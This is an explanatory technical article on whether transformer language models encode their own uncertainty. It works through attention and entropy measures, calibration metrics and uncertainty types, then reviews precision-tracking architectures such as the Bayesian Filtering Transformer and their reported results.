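# Do transformers represent their own uncertainty? Hidden states, attention entropy and what each reveals

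## What hidden states, attention and uncertainty estimates are

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. The network holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer in turn revises these vectors. The standard design doesn't reserve any number in a vector to record how reliable the others are.

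Researchers want to know whether the network works out such a margin anyway and stores it in the vectors. This matters in practice because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked a model for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model gave a definite answer and, when asked, put its confidence at 100%, but the answer failed a fact-check. If the vectors behind that answer contained signs of uncertainty, a monitor could detect them even though the text gave no warning.

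### One token through one layer

When a transformer processes the last token of the prompt "The capital of Australia is", it first looks up the embedding for "is", a vector of $d$ numbers. Gemma 3-4B-IT, a small Google model, has $d = 2{,}560$ and 34 layers. The hidden state $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $p$ after $\ell$ layers. The formulas here use lighter notation than those in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which writes out each step for the "pre-norm" design that most current models share.

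A layer begins by normalising the vector:

$$\bar h_p = \frac{h_p}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_{p,i}^2}} \odot \gamma$$

The division brings every vector to the same length. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor from the list $\gamma$. Doubling every number in $h_p$ leaves $\bar h_p$ unchanged.

Next comes attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Several attention heads work side by side, each with its own learned matrices, which turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value:

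$$q_p = \bar h_p W_q, \qquad k_p = \bar h_p W_k, \qquad v_p = \bar h_p W_v$$

The head compares the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including its own. (Later positions are off limits, since the model has to predict them.) The dot product of query and key, scaled by the width of the head, is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

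$$s_{pj} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{pj} = \frac{e^{s_{pj}}}{\sum_{i \le p} e^{s_{pi}}}$$

Most models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that a score can reflect how far apart two tokens are. With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head outputs only the weighted average of the value vectors, $o_p = \sum_j \alpha_{pj} v_j$, and not how widely they spread around it.

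The layer joins the outputs of its $m$ heads end to end, multiplies them by one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector it started from. A feed-forward network then makes a second addition, working on each position separately:

$$\hat h_p = h_p^{(\ell)} + [o_p^{1}; \dots; o_p^{m}]\,W_o, \qquad h_p^{(\ell+1)} = \hat h_p + \text{FFN}(\text{norm}(\hat h_p))$$

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the classic feed-forward formula, $\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, along with its newer variants. The classic version expands the vector to about four times its width, sets the negative entries to zero and projects the result back down. Attention and the feed-forward step both add to the vector rather than replace it, so the hidden state at any depth is the embedding plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

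After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole readout in one line:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_t^{(L)})\big)$$

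The final normalisation removes the length of the last hidden state, so that length cannot convey confidence to the output. Every vector that reaches the unembedding matrix lies on one fixed surface, which *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) treats as a sphere, and the network can sharpen its prediction only by changing the hidden state's direction. In earlier layers, length does affect the output indirectly, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

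### Measuring how spread out a distribution is

Attention weights and next-token probabilities are both lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one, so the same formulas measure their spread. The best known is Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one entry has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ entries share the weight equally. Attention entropy is the entropy of one head's attention weights, and it measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the positions it reads from. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the output distribution, and it measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

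Shannon's formula belongs to a family that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, defines the Rényi entropy of order $q$ as $\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_i p_i^q$, which approaches Shannon entropy as $q$ approaches 1. At order 2 it becomes

$$H_2(p) = -\log \sum_i p_i^2$$

The effective number of positions is $N_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Its logarithm, $-\log\sum_i p_i^2$, is the order-2 Rényi entropy $H_2$, so each can be computed from the other.

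The name "effective number" fits because the formula gives the correct count in easy cases, such as 3 for five positions with weights of one third, one third, one third, zero and zero. Leinster also interprets $N_{\text{eff}}$ as the average number of pairs of positions one must draw at random, according to the weights, to get a pair in which both positions are the same. The head above, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, attends to 1.96 effective positions. The exponential of its Shannon entropy, another kind of count, is 2.30.

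The order-2 count never exceeds the Shannon count, and the gap between them grows when a head spreads a little attention over many positions. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one position and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 others. The Shannon count is 2.19 and the order-2 count is 1.23. If the same 0.1 is spread over 1,000 positions, the Shannon count rises to 2.76 while the order-2 count stays at 1.23. So Shannon entropy can rise in long prompts even when the head still puts nine tenths of its attention on one position.

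Published work uses both Shannon and order-2 entropy. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) calls $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ the effective number of keys a query attends to, and *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes order-2 entropy for each head. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the weights of all heads in a layer, then computes Shannon entropy and divides it by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. Averaging the heads first can change the result. If two heads each attend to a single, different position, each has zero entropy, but their averaged weights are one half and one half, with an entropy of $\log 2$. Results called "attention entropy" are therefore often not comparable.

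Long before transformers, statisticians used $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ to estimate how many independent samples a weighted set is worth. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, warn that it depends only on the weights, so two samples of equal weight count the same whether they are close together or far apart. Likewise, when it is applied to attention weights, it does not depend on what the value vectors contain.

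### Calibration and ranking

To test whether low entropy goes with right answers, researchers need answers already marked right or wrong. The test involves two checks, and a score can pass one and fail the other.

A score is calibrated if it works as a probability. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. Formally, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$ for every $p$. To estimate the departure from this, expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

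$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

AUROC depends only on how the scores order the answers. It is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five correctly and five wrongly, and three different methods assign confidence to the answers.

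| Method | Score on each right answer | Score on each wrong answer | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1 |

Method A ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 50%. Method B is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers to trust. Method C appears excellent at both ranking and calibration, but its ECE is low only because all ten scores fall in one bin, where overconfidence on wrong answers cancels underconfidence on right ones. With a separate bin for each score, its ECE would be 0.48. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

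Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order, so rescaling can correct the confidence values without harming a good ranking. For the same reason, it cannot fix a poor ranking. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a case with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. The fitted constants, mostly between 5 and 10, pulled all confidences down towards average accuracy. ECE became competitive with that of much better methods, but AUROC remained poor.

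*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, but not every score is one. An attention entropy of 0.83, for example, does not mean an 83% chance of being correct. AUROC can be computed directly from attention entropy scores, but ECE requires first fitting a function that converts them into probabilities.

Training encourages a model's output probabilities to be calibrated. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and on average this loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the true one. Models can still end up miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly,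 it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. The loss encourages calibration in the hidden states only through their effect on the output.

### Uncertain about what?

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, such as the flip of a fair coin, and no amount of training can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of the seventh decimal of √2, which is fixed at 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6.

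For a model whose weights $w$ are themselves uncertain after training on data $D$, an identity separates the two. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, state it as

$$H\big(p(y \mid x, D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy that would remain if the weights were known exactly. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between prediction and weights, which measures how much predictions differ across plausible settings of the weights. Suppose two settings are equally plausible. If both give heads a probability of 50%, the total is $\log 2$ and all aleatoric. If one gives heads 100% and the other 0%, the total is still $\log 2$ but all epistemic. The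 combined prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so its entropy alone doesn't distinguish them.

Measuring the mutual information would take many plausible networks, but a deployed language model has only one setting of the weights. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), no tractable estimator for the mutual information exists at the scale of language models. A single model's predictive entropy can still be high for a fact it never learned, because spreading the probability worked best in training. It can be just as high when the model has learned the answer but could word it in several ways, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes.

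The missing knowledge can also be in the prompt rather than the weights. Consider the prompt "Maria left the key in the drawer or in the box. The key is in the". A model could know everything about keys and still be unsure how to continue, but one more sentence of context would settle it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that this uncertainty is also epistemic. They measure it as the average drop in entropy from adding context $C$, $H[P(Y \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\,H[P(Y \mid X, C)]$. Others have classed ambiguity that a clarifying question could remove as aleatoric, because it lies in the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition. In their view, the boundary depends on what one is able to find out, so even a coin toss is epistemic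 for someone who could measure the coin's exact motion.

In transformers, uncertainty about the context and uncertainty about the weights differ in whether a single pass could compute them. The prompt and the rules that generate such prompts determine how uncertain one should be about a fact in the context. A network with fixed weights could compute this in a single pass, and in an artificial task an experimenter can compare its result with the exact answer. Uncertainty about the weights depends on what other networks the same training data could have produced. A single pass has no access to those networks, so a model would need a learned substitute, such as a sign that a name is unfamiliar.

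### Four questions in one

"Do transformers represent their own uncertainty?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the architecture reserve a place for uncertainty?
2. Can an observer decode uncertainty from the hidden states?
3. Is the decoded value calibrated?
4. Does the model use it?

The formulas above show that the standard transformer design reserves no entry of the hidden state for uncertainty, but training may still have given some direction in the vector that role. Researchers can measure how well uncertainty can be decoded from the hidden states and how well calibrated the estimates are. To test whether the network uses the signal, they have to change it inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes, because a quantity can be readable in the hidden states without affecting anything downstream.

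Predictive entropy can trivially be decoded from a transformer's final hidden state. One normalisation, one matrix and a softmax turn that state into the output distribution, which determines the entropy. This holds for every transformer, including an untrained one with random weights.

Moving to earlier layers does not by itself make the claim less trivial. Qasim and colleagues prove that the hidden states of all positions at any one layer fix the output distribution, since everything after that layer is a deterministic computation. Even the embeddings therefore determine predictive entropy, although computing it from them requires running the rest of the model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for practically all settings of the weights, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. It also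 reports no two identical states in billions of comparisons across six models. A powerful enough decoder could thus recover the whole prompt from that one vector, and work out anything that follows from the prompt. Because the presence of information is such a weak standard, researchers restrict themselves to probes, which are small, usually linear models that can pick up only what the network has already made easy to read.

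The final state, the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies, holds more information than the entropy of the next-token distribution but no more than the full distribution. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this vector can be recovered from the full distribution, up to a linear map, as long as the matrix is not degenerate. The information that entropy leaves out can matter. A model split evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney" has the same predictive entropy as one split evenly between "Canberra" and "the", but only the first split reflects uncertainty about Australia's capital.

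The remaining question is whether a simple readout from the hidden states predicts errors better or earlier than predictive entropy does. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply with "The capital of Australia is". The next token is almost certainly "The", so predictive entropy is close to zero, whichever city the model names five words later. If a linear probe on the hidden state at that point can already separate questions the model will answer correctly from those it will get wrong, the state contains information about errors that next-token entropy does not.

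## What an attention head averages and what it leaves out

Attention heads are the only route by which a position can receive evidence from elsewhere in the prompt about how far to trust a fact. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. An average doesn't determine how far apart the averaged values were, so statisticians usually report a margin of error with it, but a head outputs only the average.

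### A weighted mean without a variance

The head's formula is older than neural networks. Kernel regression, which dates from 1964, estimates an unknown quantity at a location $x$ from known values $y_j$ at other locations, giving nearby ones more weight:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_j K(x, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

One could estimate the price of a house, for example, by averaging recent sales and giving the closest ones the most weight. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) states that an attention head computes exactly this kind of weighted average, with keys as the locations, values as the known prices, and $\exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})$ as the kernel $K$.

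Kriging does a similar job but also reports a variance. Geologists developed it to estimate ore grades between samples, and machine learning researchers know it as Gaussian-process regression. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give its two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\tau$:

$$\mu = k_x^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} Y, \qquad \tau = \kappa(x,x) + \sigma^2 - k_x^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

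Here $Y$ lists the known values, $k_x$ contains the similarities between the new location and each known one, $G$ contains the similarities among the known locations, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. With one known value $y$, $\kappa(x,x) = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the kriging estimate is $0.82y$ with variance 0.36 if the new location has similarity 0.9 to the known one. If the similarity is 0.1, the estimate is $0.09y$ with variance 1.09, just below the variance of 1.1 with no data. A softmax head with a single position to read outputs $y$ in both cases.

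The kriging variance depends on where the known points are, and the values $Y$ don't appear in it. A second variance, $\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j - o)^2$, measures how much the averaged values differ. Anyone with the weights and the values can compute it, but a head doesn't output it either.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, interprets the head's average using Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one position holds the relevant information, and the query is a copy of that position's key with Gaussian noise of variance $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ added to each entry. Suppose also that a position's prior probability increases with the length of its key, according to a specific formula. The softmax weights are then the posterior probabilities of the positions, and the head's output is the posterior mean, which is the guess at that information with the lowest expected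 squared error. Such a prior exists for any set of keys, so every head can be interpreted this way, and the interpretation is not evidence that a trained head's weights are accurate probabilities.

Even a perfect posterior mean leaves out the spread of the distribution. In Chedid's example, two equally probable values of −1 and 1 average to 0 and have a variance of 1. Two values of 0 would have the same average but no variance.

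### Good matches and poor matches can get the same weights

Softmax also discards how well the best key matched. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses this property to reduce the scores to the differences between them.

An attention head with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 for four positions gives them weights of 0.948, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.017. Scores of −5, −9, −9 and −9 give the same weights, although the first set includes a strong match and even the best match in the second is weak. The sum of the exponentials is 156.6 for the first set but only 0.0071 for the second. In kernel regression, the corresponding sum is small where data are sparse, so a small sum can serve as a warning. An attention head divides by the sum, so its output doesn't show how large the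 sum was.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a head's weights must sum to one, so the head can't lower them all when no token is relevant. A simple remedy is to add an extra score that belongs to no real position and has a value vector of zero. If this score is fixed at 0, it takes 0.6% of the weight in the first case and 99.3% in the second, so the head's output nearly vanishes when nothing matches.

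*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested an added score of this kind in language models with 124 million parameters. Attention to the first position fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, which suggests that the unmodified model had been using that position as a substitute for a "none of these" option. This pattern is called an attention sink, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows that softmax attention needs it for certain tasks. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) instead removes the competition between positions. Its design measures each query-key similarity on a fixed scale from −1 to 1 and converts it to a relevance value independently of the others, so a head can select no positions.

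Attention weights lose all information about how well positions match the query only when every score rises or falls by the same amount. If one position's score stays fixed, the other scores change relative to it, so the weight on that position reflects how well the others match.

### Four positions, one average

An example with four positions shows why neither an attention head's output nor its attention entropy can substitute for the variance the head leaves out. For simplicity, each value vector in the example has only one entry.

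| Weights | Values | Output | Attention entropy (nats) | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.25 each | 3, −1, 3, −1 | 1 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3, −1, 3, −1 | 2.92 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

When an attention head weights four positions equally, values that all agree and values that conflict sharply produce the same output and the same attention entropy if both sets average 1. The head passes only that average to later layers.

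In the last row, attention is sharp and the weighted variance is small. The head puts 97% of its weight on the first key, whose value is 3. If the correct value is −1, that weight is on an error, but the entropy is still 0.17. Low entropy means that the first key matched the query much better than the other keys did. It doesn't depend on whether the value stored at that position is correct.

The meaning of the variance depends on what the average is for. In Chedid's interpretation, one position is right and the others are irrelevant. With uniform weights and values of 3, −1, 3 and −1, the right value is equally likely to be 3 or −1, and the variance of 4 measures the uncertainty about it. Alternatively, the four positions could be independent noisy measurements of one quantity. Averaging then cancels some of the noise, and the estimated variance of the average is only 4/3. For measurements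 with equal noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2 / N_{\text{eff}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of positions. Spreading attention more widely therefore *reduces* uncertainty when the positions are repeated measurements, but indicates uncertainty when only one of them can be right.

A value can also be unreliable in itself. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) assigns a variance to each value and passes it through attention with the formula $\text{Var}(o) = \sum_j \alpha_j^2\, \text{Var}(v_j)$, which treats the weights as exact. If each value has variance 1, the output variance is 0.25 for uniform weights over four positions and 0.94 for the sharp weights. The standard design doesn't provide the value variances this formula needs.

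### The Bayesian Filtering Transformer

*Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (Long, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bayesian Filtering Transformer, developed at LinkedIn. It redesigns the transformer layer to track a precision, the inverse of the variance, for every entry of every hidden state.

The Bayesian Filtering Transformer draws on the Kalman filter, a 1960 algorithm for tracking a moving object, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate and its precision. When a measurement arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction it moves, called the gain, depends on how precise the measurement is compared with the estimate. Between measurements, the filter predicts the next state and adjusts the precision. In the transformer, attention supplies the measurement, the addition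 to the residual stream is the update, and the feed-forward network makes the prediction. Successive layers correspond to successive time steps.

**Weighting by precision.** Each position $j$ has an overall precision $\bar\lambda_j$, the mean over the entries of its hidden state. The layer multiplies each ordinary attention weight by this precision and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \frac{\alpha_j \bar\lambda_j}{\sum_i \alpha_i \bar\lambda_i}, \qquad o = \sum_j \tilde\alpha_j v_j$$

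Two equally relevant positions with precisions of 4 and 1 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding $\log \bar\lambda_j$ to each attention score before the softmax gives the same weights, so the change takes one line of code.

**Estimating the variance of the average.** For each entry, the layer computes

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(o) = \frac{\sum_j \tilde\alpha_j (v_j - o)^2 + \nu \sigma_0^2}{N_{\text{eff}} + \nu}$$

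and takes the inverse as the precision of the observation, $\lambda^{\text{obs}}$. The sum is the weighted variance from the table above. Dividing by $N_{\text{eff}}$ rewards averages over many positions. The terms with $\nu$ act as one imaginary extra measurement ($\nu = 1$, $\sigma_0^2 = 1/d_{\text{head}}$). Without them, the usual estimator divides by $N_{\text{eff}} - 1$ and breaks down when a head attends to a single position.

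With $d_{\text{head}} = 32$, the four rows of the table get precisions of 160, 1.2, 66 and 6.0. The formula separates the agreeing positions from the conflicting ones, which the plain average can't do. But a head that puts all its weight on one position gets a precision of 64 whatever the value there, because the average includes no other value that could conflict with it.

The formula also assumes that the values are independent measurements of the same quantity. That assumption may be reasonable for a shopper's past purchases, each a noisy sign of the shopper's taste. It fits less well when, according to the prompt, a key is in either the drawer or the box, because averaging the two locations doesn't give a better estimate of where the key is.

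**Updating the hidden state.** Entry by entry, the layer then computes a gain $K$ and updates both the state and its precision:

$$K = \frac{\lambda^{\text{obs}}}{\lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}}, \qquad h' = h + K o, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \lambda^{\text{obs}}$$

If $\lambda$ and $\lambda^{\text{obs}}$ are both 10, the gain is 0.5 and the new precision is 20.

**Passing precision through the feed-forward network.** The feed-forward step changes the hidden state, so it has to change the precision as well:

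$$\lambda'' = \left(\frac{(1+J)^2}{\lambda'} + Q\right)^{-1}$$

For each entry, $J$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to the same entry of its input. If $J = 0$, the variance passes through unchanged. If $J = 1$, any error in the entry doubles, so its variance quadruples and a precision of 20 falls to 5. The learned term $Q$ adds more variance, called process noise in filtering. With $Q = 0.1$, the precision falls further, from 5 to 3.3. Without $Q$, precision would tend to build up from layer to layer until the gain approached zero and attention could no longer change the state.

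The model also needs starting precisions. For recommendation, Long and colleagues based them partly on how often each item occurs in the data and let a small network of about 800 parameters adjust them. For language models they had no comparable signal of reliability, so the small network alone determined the differences between tokens. In a small two-layer recommendation model, the new layer added 8–12% to training time.

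### Results on recommendation and noisy fine-tuning

Long and colleagues put the new layer into three existing recommendation models, SASRec, BERT4Rec and HSTU. Each model predicts the next item in a user's history from the earlier ones. The measure in the table is the hit rate, which is how often the item the user chose next was among the model's top ten. Each figure is the relative change over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

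| Dataset | SASRec | BERT4Rec | HSTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | +3.8% | +3.5% | +2.8% |
| Amazon Sports | +5.1% | +7.8% | +7.6% |
| Amazon Instruments | +3.7% | +7.1% | +15.1% |
| Amazon Games | +2.0% | −0.4% | +5.5% |
| Amazon Toys | +1.6% | +3.8% | +3.2% |
| Amazon Beauty | +1.0% | +2.8% | +4.8% |

Sixteen of the 18 changes were statistically significant, but they are modest in absolute terms. The 15.1% gain is a rise in hit rate from 9.5% to 10.9%. For HSTU, Long and colleagues used a different variance estimator because its attention weights don't sum to one, and they added a feed-forward network because the original has none. To check that the added network wasn't responsible for the gains, they also compared against HSTU with a feed-forward network but no precision. The version with precision still did better on five of six datasets, by up to 19.1%, and slightly worse on MovieLens.

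If tracking precision helps, it should help most where there is little evidence. With SASRec on the Sports data, the hit rate rose by 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4% for the most popular fifth. On MovieLens, the increases were 13.3% and 3.7%.

The precisions inside the trained model look less like a measure of knowledge. In the second layer of SASRec on Sports, Long and colleagues found a precision of about 16 for rare items and 10 for popular ones, even though the model has learned least about rare items. Item frequency was only weakly correlated with precision, however. They explain that rare items have noisy neighbours, which add little precision in the attention step. But a low starting precision plus a small addition should still give a low total, so the higher precision for rare items has to come from something else, such as the feed-forward step or the learned part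 of the starting precisions. Long and colleagues conclude that precision tracking works as a regulariser, which improves how the feed-forward network learns about rare items during training.

The language experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In the first, Long and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing a share of the words in the training answers with wrong ones. They tested it on 10,570 questions and scored its answers by word overlap with the correct ones (F1, from 0 to 1), again averaging the scores over 20 runs.

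| Answer words corrupted | Standard layer | Bayesian filtering layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.359 | +8.3% |
| 10% | 0.290 | 0.288 | −0.7% |
| 20% | 0.293 | 0.300 | +2.1% |
| 30% | 0.280 | 0.291 | +3.9% |
| 40% | 0.284 | 0.299 | +5.1% |

The gain was 3.9% pooled over all noise levels. Focal loss, which gives hard tokens more weight in training, gained only 0.3% overall, so simple reweighting probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the largest gain came on clean data, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on noise. Long and colleagues reply that even clean answers mix easy and hard tokens.

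In the second experiment, each question came with one passage that contained the answer and several irrelevant ones. The gain was 10.3% with five passages and 4.5% with twenty. The pooled gain of 7.8% was significant, but the gain at each individual number of passages was not. The gain was again smaller when there was more noise, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that precision tracking helps most where the signal is weakest.

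All these experiments measure prediction accuracy. They don't test whether a precision of 10 corresponds to an error variance of 0.1. Such a test would be hard to design because an entry of a hidden state has no agreed true value to compare it with. One could still test whether high precision predicts correct answers.

### Is the standard layer the case of uniform precision?

Long and colleagues' claim that the ordinary transformer is a special case of their design holds for the attention weights but not for the gain. In this special case, every precision $\lambda$ equals 1 and there is no process noise. The attention weights match because equal precisions cancel in the formula for $\tilde\alpha_j$. If the claim also held for the gain, ordinary transformers would already be Bayesian filters that treat every token as equally reliable.

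An ordinary layer adds the full attention output to the residual stream, so $K = 1$. But with $\lambda = 1$, the gain formula gives $K = \lambda^{\text{obs}} / (1 + \lambda^{\text{obs}})$, which is 0.5 when the observation's precision is 1 and 0.91 when it is 10, and approaches 1 only as $\lambda^{\text{obs}}$ grows without limit. In Kalman terms, an ordinary layer's update is equivalent to assuming that every attention output is infinitely more precise than the state it updates.

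The paper's measurements illustrate the same point. Long and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and computed the gain their formula would assign to each head in a published language model with 1 billion parameters. In late layers, the gain was between 0.6 and 0.85. They also report that a predicted gain matched the measured one to within 0.28% as the context grew longer, but both numbers come from the same formula applied to the same attention patterns, so the match provides little evidence about how the model works.

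The update itself also differs from a Kalman filter's. The textbook version adds the gain times the *difference* between the observation $y$ and the prior estimate:

$$h' = h + K(y - h)$$

Suppose the estimate is 10, the observation is 12, and both are equally precise, so $K = 1/2$. The textbook update gives 11. The Bayesian Filtering Transformer's formula, if its attention output is an observation, adds $K$ times the observation itself to the estimate, which gives 16. With $K = 1$, the textbook filter replaces the estimate with 12, while the residual stream adds 12 to 10 and gets 22.

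The two updates agree if the attention output already represents the difference, which is 2 in this example. A trained head could learn to output differences, since its value and output matrices can take any form, but the architecture doesn't ensure this. If a head did, the variance estimate would still work, because subtracting the same $h$ from every value doesn't change their spread. The Kalman filter is therefore better understood as the inspiration for the new layer than as a description of ordinary layers.

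### Other ways to build uncertainty in

Three other recent designs add uncertainty to attention or replace attention with a mechanism that tracks uncertainty. They differ in where the uncertainty comes from and in what their experiments measure.

| Design | Source of the uncertainty | Effect on the model | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Filtering Transformer | Disagreement among values, plus learned starting precisions | Reweights positions and scales the attention output | Recommendation hit rate; F1 after noisy fine-tuning |
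| Robust Filter Attention | A learned noise model based on distance between tokens | Lowers the weight of distant or inconsistent tokens | Next-token prediction, including on contexts longer than in training |
| Kalman Linear Attention | A running precision, updated at every token | Controls how much each token changes a fixed-size memory | State tracking, recall and commonsense questions |
| UAT-LITE | Variation of token embeddings under random dropout | Rescales attention scores | Calibration of classifiers |

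*Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) treats each earlier token as a noisy measurement of a state that drifts over time. The model carries the token's content forward to the current position and weights it by how well it agrees with the query, given the noise expected over that distance. On language modelling, the method matched or beat the standard rotary position method within the training length and stayed stable on longer contexts, where the standard method degraded sharply. Its precisions aren't meant as an accurate margin of error. Racioppo notes that the method treats overlapping measurements as independent, so it overstates the total precision, increasingly as the context grows.

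The Bayesian Filtering Transformer updates its precisions from layer to layer. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a Kalman filter along the sequence, updating a stored mean and precision with each new token. With one or two blocks, its layer solved a task that requires tracking a long chain of permutations, whereas softmax attention needs more layers as the chain grows. This result is evidence of greater computational power, which comes from the way precision enters the update, but not evidence that the precision is calibrated.

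UAT-LITE, by Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), is the only one of the four whose main experiments measure calibration. It needs no retraining. It runs a BERT text classifier ten times with dropout, which switches off random entries, and measures how much each token's embedding varies between runs. It then multiplies attention scores by a factor that shrinks as this variation grows. Over three tasks, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.096, although it rose on one, sentiment classification. Averaging ten dropout runs without changing attention gave a lower average ECE of 0.089, and simple temperature scaling of the output gave 0.037. UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a normal run.

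Scaling down an uncertain position's score, as UAT-LITE can, increases that position's weight if the score is negative. Suppose the first of four positions is uncertain and the method halves its score. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 become 2.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the uncertain position loses weight. Scores of −5, −9, −9 and −9 start with the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but they become −2.5, −9, −9 and −9, so the uncertain position gains weight. Adding the logarithm of a precision, as the Bayesian Filtering Transformer does, avoids this. By default, UAT-LITE uses the uncertainty of the attending token, which multiplies all that token's scores by the same factor. An uncertain token then spreads its attention more evenly, but unreliable tokens don't lose weight for being unreliable.

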